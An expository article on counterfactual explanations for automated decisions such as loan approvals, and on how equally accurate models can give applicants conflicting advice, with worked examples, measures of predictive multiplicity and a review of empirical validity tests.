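# Counterfactual explanations when equally accurate models disagree

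## Counterfactual explanations and equally accurate models

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated system to reach a different decision about them. If a lender's model rejects a loan application, for example, the explanation might give a higher income or a smaller debt at which the same model would have approved it. These explanations are attractive because they don't require a description of the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of numbers, and because the applicant can act on them.

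Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but decide some individual cases differently. It is very common in machine learning, and it complicates counterfactual explanations because each explanation describes only one model. A lender, for example, could often have chosen another model that was just as accurate. If an applicant clears a debt because one model would then approve the loan, the other model may still reject the application.

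### The least-cost change

Most of the work concerns binary classifiers, models that sort people into two groups. Such a model takes a list of facts about a person, the input x, and computes a score, f(x). It approves the person if f(x) ≥ t, where t is a fixed threshold, and rejects them otherwise. M(x) denotes this decision.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought these explanations into the debate over what European data protection law owes to people subject to automated decisions. Their standard example tells an applicant that the lender refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. Many such statements can be true at once, so they asked for the "closest possible world", a notion they took from philosophy: the smallest change that brings about the other outcome. Jiang,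 Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey, write this as an optimisation problem:

find the x′ that minimises cost(x, x′), subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x).

A hypothetical lender's model scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 5 scores 20, so the model rejects the application. Raising income to 40 or paying off the whole debt would bring the score to 30. Both changes are valid for this model, meaning that they change its decision. Raising income to 35 is not valid, because the score only reaches 25.

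Cost is a distance between the original input and the changed one, used as a proxy for the person's effort. If we measure it as the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), clearing the debt is a distance of 5 and the pay rise is a distance of 10, so the explanation is "clear your debt". If we use straight-line distance instead, the smallest valid change is to earn 2 more and owe 4 less, a distance of about 4.5. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and the explanation changes only because we measured distance differently.

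The choice of distance measure matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average because its numerical range is small. It raised one student's average from 2.7 to 8.4. They recommended the L1 norm instead, with the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. With this measure, the student's grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. This measure also tends to change few features at a time, which makes the result easier to explain.

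For the Black students in the sample, the search also proposed a change of race. This is useful evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but it is worthless as advice. Researchers therefore distinguish recourse, which is a counterfactual explanation used as advice on how to obtain a favourable decision, from counterfactual explanation in general. A search for recourse has to hold immutable features such as race or age fixed.

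When a counterfactual can change only the features that a person can change, there may be none that alters the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) gives an example with d yes-or-no features that a person can change and one that they cannot. The score is the number of changeable features the person has, minus a penalty of more than 1 if the immutable feature is present, and the threshold is d. Anyone with the immutable feature falls short even after doing everything the model rewards. Money and time also limit what people can change. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) gives each person a budget, and a valid change that exceeds the budget does not help them.

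When recourse exists, it often takes more than one form. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) reprints an example in which a rejected credit applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. All three options are valid for the one classifier that produced them.

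### Where equally accurate models come from

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the phenomenon its popular name, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. His simplest case is a regression that may use only five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations. Each would lead a reader to a different conclusion about which variables matter, because only one variable appears in more than one equation.

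More flexible models behave the same way. Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data and got a decision tree quite different from the original, with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and the runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was concerned with what statisticians infer from a fitted model. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the modeller cannot determine which model generated the data.

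Any step in building a model can have this effect. According to *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022), developers decide which features to include, which people's records to train on, whether to use a linear model or a random forest, and which random numbers to start from, and different decisions would often have led to other models that perform about as well. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains why. As long as a model makes errors, another model can in principle make the same number of errors about different people, so multiplicity is not a sign that the developer was careless.

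Two ways of gathering these models into a set run through the literature, and the difference between them matters for any promise made to an applicant. Competing models are a finite list of about equally accurate models for one task, such as twenty networks that a bank has actually trained. The list may mix model classes, as Jabbari's does. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given class F whose loss L, the measure of its errors, is within a small tolerance ε of the best one:

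R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }, where f* is the model with the lowest loss.

If loss is the error rate, the best linear model errs on 20% of cases, and ε is one percentage point, then the set contains every linear model that errs on at most 21% of cases, including models nobody has trained. Definitions vary a little, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures the tolerance from a reference model rather than the best one. The reference model could be a flowchart that a hospital's emergency room already uses.

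Listing a whole Rashomon set is generally intractable, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, although Frohnapfel and colleagues point to sparse decision trees as a class for which researchers have done it. Researchers usually train a pool of models instead and keep those that perform nearly as well as the best one. The result, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls an "empirical Rashomon set", is a sample that can miss much of the full set.

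### Measuring the disagreement

The standard measures come from Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both start from a baseline model h₀, the one the developer would normally deploy, and compare it with the other models in its Rashomon set S. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one model in S would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer swapped the baseline for a single other model. For n people,

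ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity looks for the least favourable model separately for each person, while discrepancy has to settle on one model for everybody.

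An example with ten loan applicants illustrates both. Five would repay and five would default, and three models determine who gets a loan.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model A approves | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model B approves | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
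| Model C approves | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Of ten applicants, model A is wrong about 1 and 2, and model B is wrong about 3 and 4. Each makes only two errors, but they disagree on four people. Their overall statistics don't show this disagreement, since each model approves five applicants, rejects one who would have repaid and accepts one who would have defaulted. With A as the baseline and B as its only rival, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 40%. If we add model C, which is wrong about 5 and 6, discrepancy stays at 40% because C also differs from A on four people. Ambiguity rises to 60% because the decisions for six of the ten applicants now depend on which model is used.

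Two such models can disagree on at most four cases. With only two possible decisions, models differ on a case only if exactly one of them is wrong about it, so they can't have more disagreements than combined errors. Marx and colleagues show that discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε.

Discrepancy on real data can be well below that ceiling and still be worrying. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to records of 5,380 people from the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled, to predict whether each person would be rearrested. The best classifier had a training error of 32.7%, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the bound allows a discrepancy of about 66%. They found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent rearrest, the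 decision depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African-American people and 37.2% of white people.

Models err about a third of the time on these problems, which leaves plenty of room for conflict, so the percentages should not be carried over to tasks where models are nearly always right. A pool of trained models can miss much of this conflict. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 classifiers by varying the settings of a standard training method, they measured an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same COMPAS records, compared with 44% and 17% from a search over all linear classifiers within the tolerance.

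Disagreement between models can grow even as their accuracy improves, because developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, whose individual predictions depend more on chance differences in training. Black and colleagues prove that models must come to agree as their error approaches the lowest achievable, but real models are far from that point. Growing disagreement is compatible with this result, which sets an upper bound on disagreement but doesn't determine how close real models come to it.

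### Disagreement about the applicant and about the change

Breiman had asked how anyone could tell which of several equally good models gives the correct explanation. Marx and colleagues applied this question to lending, where competing models may give contradictory explanations for the same refused applicant. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues, one of whom worked at the German credit bureau Schufa, published the first study devoted to counterfactual explanations under multiplicity. They describe a lender that gives advice based on one model and later replaces it, and a lender that is unsure from the start which of several models with almost identical test error to use. Wachter and colleagues had promised only to tell people what would change the outcome under the current model, which is not enough for an applicant who spends a year paying off a debt.

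Equally accurate models can cause two problems, which need different remedies. The first is that the models can disagree about an applicant. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unemployed 33-year-old with a low credit rating who applies for a loan. Two of the bank's three models reject the application and the third accepts it. A counterfactual explanation for either rejecting model describes a way to get the loan, while one for the accepting model describes a way to lose it. Until the bank has a rule for combining the models' outputs into one decision, such as a majority vote, it isn't clear what needs explaining.

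The other is that both models reject the applicant but disagree about which change would lead to approval. The invented lender's model subtracts twice the debt from the income and approves scores of at least 30. An equally accurate rival might double the income, subtract the debt once and approve scores of at least 65. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 5 scores 20 on the original model and 55 on the rival, so both reject them. Measured by the sum of the changes in income and debt, the smallest valid change is 5 for each model, but the original requires clearing the debt and the rival requires earning 5 more. Clearing the debt raises the rival's score only to 60, and earning 5 more raises the original's only to 25, so whichever change the applicant makes, the other model still rejects them.

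Models can differ in this way even when they make the same prediction for every record in the data. Black and colleagues use the term "procedural multiplicity" for equally accurate models that reach their decisions differently, and cite a pair of credit models with identical predictions, one of which bases its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. They also note that a rejected applicant might ask why the lender chose the model that makes recourse harder for them when the other would have made all the same predictions. The lender could not justify that choice on grounds of accuracy.

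Ambiguity and discrepancy compare decisions on people as they are now, so they do not capture this kind of conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores, counting a person when their estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount between models, but the extended measures also use only the person's present data. The two models that give the applicant incompatible advice make the same decision about the applicant today, so a report on decisions would show perfect agreement and a vote between the models would be unanimous.

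## Why a change that satisfies one model can fail another

The smallest change that gets an applicant accepted puts them exactly on the model's decision boundary, which leaves no room for error. The boundary is the line, or the surface when there are more than two features, where the model's score equals the threshold. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) proves this result for any accepted region that includes its own edge and any measure of a change's size that keeps increasing along the path from the applicant to the counterfactual. If the smallest change led to a point strictly inside the region, the path there would cross the edge earlier. The model would already accept the applicant at that crossing, so a smaller change would have been enough.

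Two equally accurate models usually have slightly different decision boundaries. If the second model's boundary is a little farther from the applicant, that model rejects the changed application, even if both models give the same predictions for everyone in the data.

### A worked example

Suppose two models use the same two features, a and b. Model f accepts when 2a + b is at least 12, and model g accepts when a + 2b is at least 12. An applicant has a = 3 and b = 3, so both models compute a score of 9 and reject the application.

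If we measure a change by straight-line distance, the shortest path to a linear boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction of the model's weights. For f this direction is (2, 1), so the path adds two units of a for every unit of b. After k such steps the applicant is at (3 + 2k, 3 + k), where f's score is 2(3 + 2k) + (3 + k) = 9 + 5k. The score reaches 12 at k = 0.6, so the nearest counterfactual for f is (4.2, 3.6), at a distance of about 1.34. But g's score there is 4.2 + 7.2 = 11.4, so g still rejects the applicant. The same calculation for g gives (3.6, 4.2), which f scores at 11.4 and rejects.

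An obvious compromise is to average the two pieces of advice, and it makes things worse.

| Point | f's score | g's score | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (3, 3) | 9 | 9 | neither |
| Nearest for f (4.2, 3.6) | 12 | 11.4 | f only |
| Nearest for g (3.6, 4.2) | 11.4 | 12 | g only |
| Average (3.9, 3.9) | 11.7 | 11.7 | neither |

The midpoint had to fail under both models because a linear model's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. Model f's score is exactly 12 at one end and less than 12 at the other, so its score at the midpoint is below 12, and the same is true of g. Satisfying both models is not hard, though, since both accept (4, 4), which is only about 5% further from the applicant than either model's own counterfactual.

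Under the L1 norm, the smallest change that satisfies f is to raise a alone from 3 to 4.5, because a counts double in f. Model g's score is then 10.5, which is 1.5 short of the threshold instead of 0.6.

The two models could still be equally accurate. They agree about everyone whose a and b are equal, because both accept such a person when that shared value is at least 4. If a and b usually rise together in the data, nearly everyone lies close to the line a = b, and the models make the same decision about almost everyone. The applicant is also on this line, but each counterfactual moves them off it into a region where one model accepts and the other rejects.

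### The condition for two linear models

The example generalises to any number of features. Let f accept when w·x ≥ t_f and let g accept when v·x ≥ t_g, where w and v are the models' weights and w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Write |w| for the length of w. If both models reject the applicant x, the distances from x to the two boundaries are

d_f = (t_f − w·x) / |w| and d_g = (t_g − v·x) / |v|.

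The nearest counterfactual for f goes the distance d_f in the direction of w:

x′ = x + d_f · w / |w|.

At that point g's score is v·x + d_f (v·w) / |w|. For g to accept, this must be at least t_g. Subtracting v·x from both sides and dividing by |v| gives the transfer condition:

d_f · cos θ ≥ d_g, where cos θ = (v·w) / (|v| |w|).

Here θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The left side is how far f's advice moves the input towards g's boundary, and the right side is the distance needed to reach it. In the example, cos θ is 4/5 and the input is 1.34 from each model's boundary, so the advice covers 1.07 of the 1.34 needed.

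If the weights point in the same direction, cos θ is 1 and only the distances matter, so advice from the stricter model works for the more lenient one but not vice versa. As the angle grows, f's advice transfers only if the applicant starts further from f's boundary than from g's. The distance to f's boundary has to be about 1.5% greater at 10 degrees, 25% greater at 37 degrees, and twice as great at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees or more the advice never transfers, because following it brings the applicant no closer to g's boundary. These angles and distances depend on the units of the features, so rescaling income or debt can change whether the advice transfers.

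When two linear models with different boundaries both reject an applicant, at least one model also rejects the other's nearest counterfactual. Suppose the applicant is at distances d_f and d_g from the boundaries of models f and g, and θ is the angle between the shortest paths to them. Model g accepts f's counterfactual only if d_f · cos θ ≥ d_g, and f accepts g's only if d_g · cos θ ≥ d_f. Both conditions can hold only if cos θ is 1 and the distances are equal, which would make the boundaries the same.

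Much of this does not depend on linearity. For any two classifiers f and g and any measure of cost, if the least-cost change for f also achieves the desired outcome under g, it must cost at least as much as the least-cost change for g, which is the minimum by definition. Apart from ties, an exact least-cost change can therefore transfer only from the model that requires the higher-cost change to the model that requires the lower-cost one. A higher cost doesn't guarantee transfer, because the change may still be in the wrong direction for the other model.

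The same reasoning limits joint validity, meaning validity for every model in a stated set. Suppose n models all reject an applicant, and each model's closest counterfactual is used as an explanation. Only the counterfactual farthest from the applicant can satisfy all the models. Unless two tie for farthest, at most one in n of these explanations is jointly valid, which is 50% for two models, 33.3% for three, 25% for four and 20% for five. Experiments can exceed these figures only if their search methods go past the closest point, there are ties, or some of the models already accept the applicant.

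### Neural networks and sparse data

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. The transfer condition therefore still holds, with each network's gradient in place of its weights, as long as the whole move stays within a single region of each network.

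Longer moves are harder to predict because the boundary can bend or come in several pieces. Black and colleagues prove that even in a network with one hidden layer, an input can move without getting closer to one piece of the boundary and still land exactly on another. They also trained pairs of models on a two-dimensional toy dataset, changing only the random seed. The linear models agreed about points far from the boundary, but the deep networks could disagree about points that looked equally far from it.

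Training barely constrains these boundaries where there are no data nearby, because two networks that agree on the training records have about the same loss however much they differ elsewhere. Linear models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the worked example, records along the line a = b hardly constrain how much weight a should have relative to b. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) approximates a Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the best weights, and this ellipsoid is widest in the directions where the loss is flattest.

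Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, build this idea into a definition of "naturally-occurring" model change. They assume that, at any fixed input, the outputs of the possible replacement models average out to the original model's output. They also assume that the variance of these outputs is small where real data occur, but it may be larger elsewhere. This matters for least-cost counterfactuals because they often fall far from real data.

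A counterfactual exactly on the boundary can fail even if the replacements' outputs vary only slightly. The original network's output there equals the threshold, so under this definition the replacements' outputs average to the threshold too. If they spread evenly on either side, half of the replacements reject the change. Good accuracy also can't rule out a failure at a particular point. Hamman and colleagues prove that for any counterfactual one can construct a very similar model that rejects it.

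The failure rate can exceed one half because a counterfactual is not a randomly chosen point on the boundary. A network trained from one seed gives higher scores than the average network in some places and lower scores in others. The nearest point it accepts tends to be where its scores are unusually high, and another network is unlikely to score that point as highly. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) makes this argument about ensembles of randomly trained models, such as random forests, and calls the resulting explanations noise. After retraining on the same data, often fewer than 50% of plain counterfactuals remained valid, and fewer than 20% did on the most complex dataset.

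### The German Credit test

Pawelczyk and colleagues remarked in 2020 that multiplicity makes the choice of model behind the advice look almost arbitrary. A small 2023 test by Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani became a common illustration of how severe this problem could be for neural networks. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, they trained between two and five networks on the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records. The networks had the same architecture, training data and accuracy, and differed only in their random seed. Jiang and colleagues' survey distinguishes this problem from that of models that change because the data have shifted.

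For each network, they generated 50 counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' method and 50 with Van Looveren and Klaise's, which also steers the search towards real data. They then checked every counterfactual on all the other networks. The whole numbers below correspond to the percentages they published.

| | 2 networks | 3 networks | 4 networks | 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals per method | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
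| Van Looveren and Klaise: valid for all | 50 (50%) | 51 (34%) | 51 (25.5%) | 49 (19.6%) |
| Wachter: valid for all | 98 (98%) | 100 (66.7%) | 149 (74.5%) | 198 (79.2%) |

The share of jointly valid counterfactuals falls from 50% to 19.6% as networks are added because their number stays at about 50 while the total grows by 50 each time. One network's counterfactuals may have worked on every network while almost none of the others did, or each applicant may have had one counterfactual that worked on every network, with different networks producing it for different applicants. The published totals are consistent with both explanations. The shares are also very close to the one-in-n ceiling for exact least-cost counterfactuals, although this method isn't guaranteed to find the least-cost change.

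The percentages for the Wachter method are odder because they fall and then rise. Adding a network can invalidate an existing counterfactual but can't make an invalid one valid, so the percentage can rise only because each new network adds 50 counterfactuals of its own. From three networks onwards, the counts of valid counterfactuals are close to 100, 150 and 200, which is what we would see if one network's counterfactuals failed and all the others succeeded. The 98% for two networks is also far above the 50% ceiling. If both networks gave the applicants the same original decisions, the search must usually have gone past the smallest change that would flip the decision.

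So changing only the seed can invalidate most of a method's explanations, which is striking given how accurate the networks were. Leofante and colleagues ran a further experiment, in what they describe as the same scenario, to test a method that combines the networks into one. Five networks in that experiment averaged 94% accuracy. Two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most about 12% of the records used to measure it.

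The test can't establish a typical failure rate, a trend in the number of networks or a ranking of the two methods. The 250 counterfactuals in the last column come from only five networks, and the 50 from each network all depend on that network's boundary, so one unusually strict or lenient network could shift a fifth of the results at once. The test also covers only one dataset and doesn't show how much the figures would vary with another set of seeds.

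### Larger measurements of plain counterfactuals

Black and colleagues ran a larger test two years earlier. For each of six datasets, they trained one base network, generated counterfactuals for it, and checked them on 100 networks that differed only in seed. The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that failed on another network, for three methods that do not protect against model change. The first minimises L1 distance and the second minimises straight-line distance. The third searches within a small radius and widens it until it finds a valid change.

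| Dataset | L1 distance | Straight-line distance | Widening radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 56% | 61% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 78% | 72% | 24% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 43% | 61% | 11% |
| Cardiotocography | 29% | 49% | 9% |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% | 30% | 12% |
| Seizure | not reported | 77% | 94% |

On German Credit, more than half of the counterfactuals from each method failed. These figures are averages over pairs of networks, so they can be compared with the two-network column of the 2023 test but not with the other columns, where a counterfactual had to satisfy every network at once. They cast doubt on whether the Wachter method's 98% is typical of explanations that seek the smallest change.

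Failure rates vary very widely across datasets, and the widening-radius method produced both the lowest and the highest. Some of this variation probably comes from where each search stops. If two networks differ only in seed, each is equally likely to require the larger change, so exact smallest-change counterfactuals should fail at least half the time on average. Failure rates of around 10% suggest that a search is overshooting the decision boundary. But each row also relies on a single base network, and if that network happened to require unusually large or small changes, testing its counterfactuals on 100 others would not average out that effect.

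Other search methods have done better. In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024) tested two popular ones on networks retrained with new seeds. GrowingSpheres samples random points in widening shells around the person until it finds a valid one. Its counterfactuals remained valid 85% of the time on the Diabetes dataset and 75% on HELOC. For DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals at once, the figures were 92% and 82%. Neither method protects against model change, but neither searches exactly for the smallest valid change. DiCE's counterfactuals on Diabetes lay nearly twice as far from the original person in straight-line distance.

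The most careful measurement so far is in Kostrzewa and Zięba's *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026). They trained five base networks for each of four datasets, then trained 25 replacements for each base network using new seeds. They treated the base network, not the individual explanation, as the unit of replication, which addresses the main weakness of the earlier tests. On the Breast Cancer dataset, only 50% of the Wachter method's counterfactuals remained valid under a new seed, although the base networks' average accuracy across the two classes was about 97%.

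They also tried seven other kinds of change, including different architectures and resampled training data. Averaged over all eight, the method's validity was 68% on Breast Cancer, 60% on Wine Quality, 59% on Diabetes and 52% on HELOC, and it varied by about 3 to 6 percentage points between base networks. These averages include small random changes to a network's weights, which are much milder than a new seed and left 96% of the Breast Cancer counterfactuals valid.

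Kostrzewa and Zięba also found that a new seed changed an average of only 4.6% of the decisions on test records across the four datasets, while it invalidated 50% of the counterfactuals on Breast Cancer.

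## Which models an explanation has to be valid for

We can't call a counterfactual's failure to transfer to another model a fault until we know which models it had to be valid for. The applicant loses nothing if it fails on a network that the lender never deploys, but the same failure could waste a year of saving if the lender switches to that network next month.

### Four definitions for several models

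*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (Alfano et al., 2025) defines four kinds of counterfactual for a set of models. In all four, the changed input x′ must lie within a chosen distance of the original input x. They differ in how many models must agree about x and how many must decide differently on x′ than on x.

- All–all: every model makes the same decision on x, and every model changes it on x′.
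- All–some: every model makes the same decision on x, and at least one changes it on x′.
- Some–all: a non-empty group of models makes the same decision on x, and every model in the group changes it on x′.
- Some–some: a non-empty group of models makes the same decision on x, and at least one model in the group changes it on x′.

One example is a loan application with two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant wants less than £10,000, and whether the loan would run for more than ten years. In the original application the answer to both is no, and three equally accurate models all reject it.

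| Application | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Features changed | Definitions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | reject | reject | reject | 0 | none |
| Smaller loan | accept | reject | reject | 1 | all except all–all |
| Longer term | accept | accept | accept | 1 | all four |
| Both changes | accept | accept | accept | 2 | all four |

Someone who generated an explanation from model 1 alone might well tell the applicant to borrow less. But the longer term is no bigger a change under this measure, and all three models accept it.

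Any all–all counterfactual is also all–some, and any all–some counterfactual is also some–all, but the converses do not hold. Some–all and some–some are equivalent, because if one model in a group changes its decision, that model by itself is a group in which every member changes. Both definitions therefore require only that at least one model changes its decision, which is true of any valid counterfactual generated from one of the models. When the models all agree about the applicant, the four definitions reduce to two distinct requirements, that every model changes its decision or that at least one does.

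Requiring an explanation to be valid for every model can mean that more has to change. Alfano and colleagues imagine three clinicians whose models compare a new patient with the same six past cases but prioritize different features. All three models predict poor health, but the clinicians suspect that the patient is well and ask which past cases they would have to disregard to get that prediction. Dropping case 5 changes the predictions for clinicians 1 and 3, and dropping case 2 changes them for clinicians 2 and 3. Changing all three predictions requires dropping two cases, which the clinicians may think is too much evidence to disregard.

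All–all also has the drawback that if one model already accepts the application, no all–all counterfactual exists, even if some change would lead every model to accept. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid this by looking for the smallest change after which two classifiers both accept, including for people whom only one of them rejects. This is closer to what an applicant wants, since nobody needs a model that already accepts them to change its decision.

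### Counting the models that change

Alfano and colleagues also offer a graded version, which counts the groups of models whose members all make the same decision on x and all change it on x′. Suppose that a models switch from rejecting to accepting and b models switch from accepting to rejecting. A group can't mix the two kinds, because its members have to agree on x. There are 2^a groups that contain only models of the first kind and 2^b that contain only models of the second, if we include the empty group each time. That counts the empty group twice, so we subtract one:

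number of groups = 2^a + 2^b − 1.

In the loan example, the smaller loan has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a count of 2 (the empty group and the group containing only model 1). The longer term has a = 3 and b = 0, which gives 8. For n models, only an all–all counterfactual reaches the maximum count of 2^n. The published definitions contain a small error, because they equate a count of at least 1 with "at least one model changes". The threshold should be 2, since the empty group always counts and an input for which no model changes therefore scores 1.

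A higher count is not always better for the applicant. Suppose three of five models reject an application. One change makes two of them accept and doesn't affect the models that already accept, so four models accept and the count is 2² + 2⁰ − 1 = 4. Another change makes the same two accept but makes one of the accepting models reject. Only three models now accept, but the count is higher, at 2² + 2¹ − 1 = 5. The count also doubles with each additional rejecting model that switches. If nine out of ten switch, the count is 512 out of a possible 1,024, only half the maximum even though the result is nearly unanimous. Reporting a and b would be simpler.

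### Similar problems with a single model

A single model can have many valid counterfactuals, like the three routes to credit in the earlier example. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations (2026)* classifies counterfactuals into necessary and sufficient reasons, and notes that sufficient reasons always exist but there can be many of them. Having many counterfactuals is harmless in itself, unlike a conflict between models, because each one works on the same model and the applicant can choose the easiest.

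The survey by Jiang and colleagues has separate categories for two problems in which the model stays the same. The first is "noisy execution", in which the applicant misses the target slightly. For example, an explanation might call for a raise of £5,342.04, which hardly anyone can arrange to the penny. The second is small changes in the original input, where two similar applicants may get very different advice.

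A counterfactual can be robust to noise without being valid under another model, and vice versa. In the earlier example, model f accepts when 2a + b is at least 12, and model g accepts when a + 2b is at least 12. The point (5.5, 3) is about 0.9 inside f's boundary, so f would still accept an applicant who fell slightly short of it, but g rejects the point itself. Both models accept (4, 4), but it lies exactly on both boundaries, so both would reject an applicant who fell slightly short in either feature.

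A random forest is one model, even though it contains many decision trees that often disagree. A lender that uses a forest combines the trees' outputs into one decision, and an explanation has to change that decision. It doesn't have to be valid for every tree, since the lender never meant any of them to decide alone. Multiplicity arises when the lender retrains and gets a different forest. A bank that permanently combines twenty networks into one decision also has a single model, although each network could have done the job alone.

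### Matching the requirement to the decision

If a lender uses one model and will still be using it when the applicant returns, the advice only has to be valid for that model. Jiang and colleagues call a prediction fixed when one model has made the decision and the others matter only as possible successors. They call it pending when the decision still depends on several models. If the decision is made by majority vote, the advice has to change the majority, which may mean changing the prediction of one model or several.

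One general definition for multiplicity requires a counterfactual to be valid for "some subset" of the models. A subset containing one model would satisfy this, so how strict the requirement is depends entirely on which subset is chosen.

A lender could also pick one of its models at random for each application. If every model is equally likely to be picked, the applicant's chance of approval is the share of models that accept the changed application, so a change that nine out of ten models accept gives a 90% chance of approval. Approval is certain only if all the models accept the change, but an applicant might reasonably prefer the 90% chance if certainty takes twice as much effort.

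When the lender is about to replace its model, the explanation has to be valid for a model that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can list the relevant models. One approach is to require validity for every model whose parameters are within a set distance of the current model's. Stępka and colleagues instead define a space of admissible models and estimate the probability that the counterfactual is valid for a model from that space. They criticize most methods for not specifying which model changes they protect against. The lender's current competing models can be a poor guide to the replacement, since a model trained on new data may not resemble any that fitted the old data well.

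### The argument that failure to transfer is a fault

On this view, a lender that uses one model and keeps it has no reason to care about transfer. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on the model ever changing. The argument is about machine learning explanations in general. Applied to counterfactuals, it runs as follows:

1. People who have been refused something are likely to take an explanation as a justification of the refusal.
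2. A justification should rest on real patterns in the world, such as a link between past and future repayment.
3. When equally accurate models give different explanations, we lack good evidence that any one of them reflects a real pattern.
4. A counterfactual that fails on other equally accurate models is an explanation of this kind.

If all four premises are true, a lender misleads applicants when it presents such a counterfactual as the explanation and doesn't mention the alternatives.

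The third premise draws on an old idea in the philosophy of science, that a result is more credible when several partly independent methods produce it. If three fully independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%. Hancox-Li cites a study of recidivism data by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, who found that among almost equally accurate models, criminal history mattered less where race mattered more. One model in which race seems unimportant is therefore little evidence that race is unimportant. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation (2024)* compares the ten best-performing models on each of 81 datasets and finds that their rankings of some features can differ substantially.

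This is good evidence against inferring facts about the world from one accurate model. But agreement between competing models is weaker evidence than it appears from the 0.8% figure. Networks that differ only in their random seed share all their training data, including its errors, and Hancox-Li doesn't settle to what extent equally accurate models count as independent.

The first premise is plausible, but it fits some explanations better than others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the notices that American credit law requires lenders to send to people they refuse. A notice gives the main reasons for the refusal, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and works as a justification. An applicant given a counterfactual learns that $5,000 more in income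 would have been enough, which is closer to an instruction. Whether people take a counterfactual as a justification or an instruction is an empirical question, and Jiang and colleagues found that none of the studies they surveyed had run user experiments on how a lack of robustness affects people's view of an explanation.

The fourth premise is the weakest for counterfactuals. Higher values of a and b raise the score in both f and g, yet each model rejects the other's nearest counterfactual. The models differ only in how much each feature counts and where the cutoff falls. The cutoff is partly the lender's choice, since it depends on how much risk the lender will accept. Outside the models, there is no income at which a person becomes creditworthy, so an explanation can't be wrong about it.

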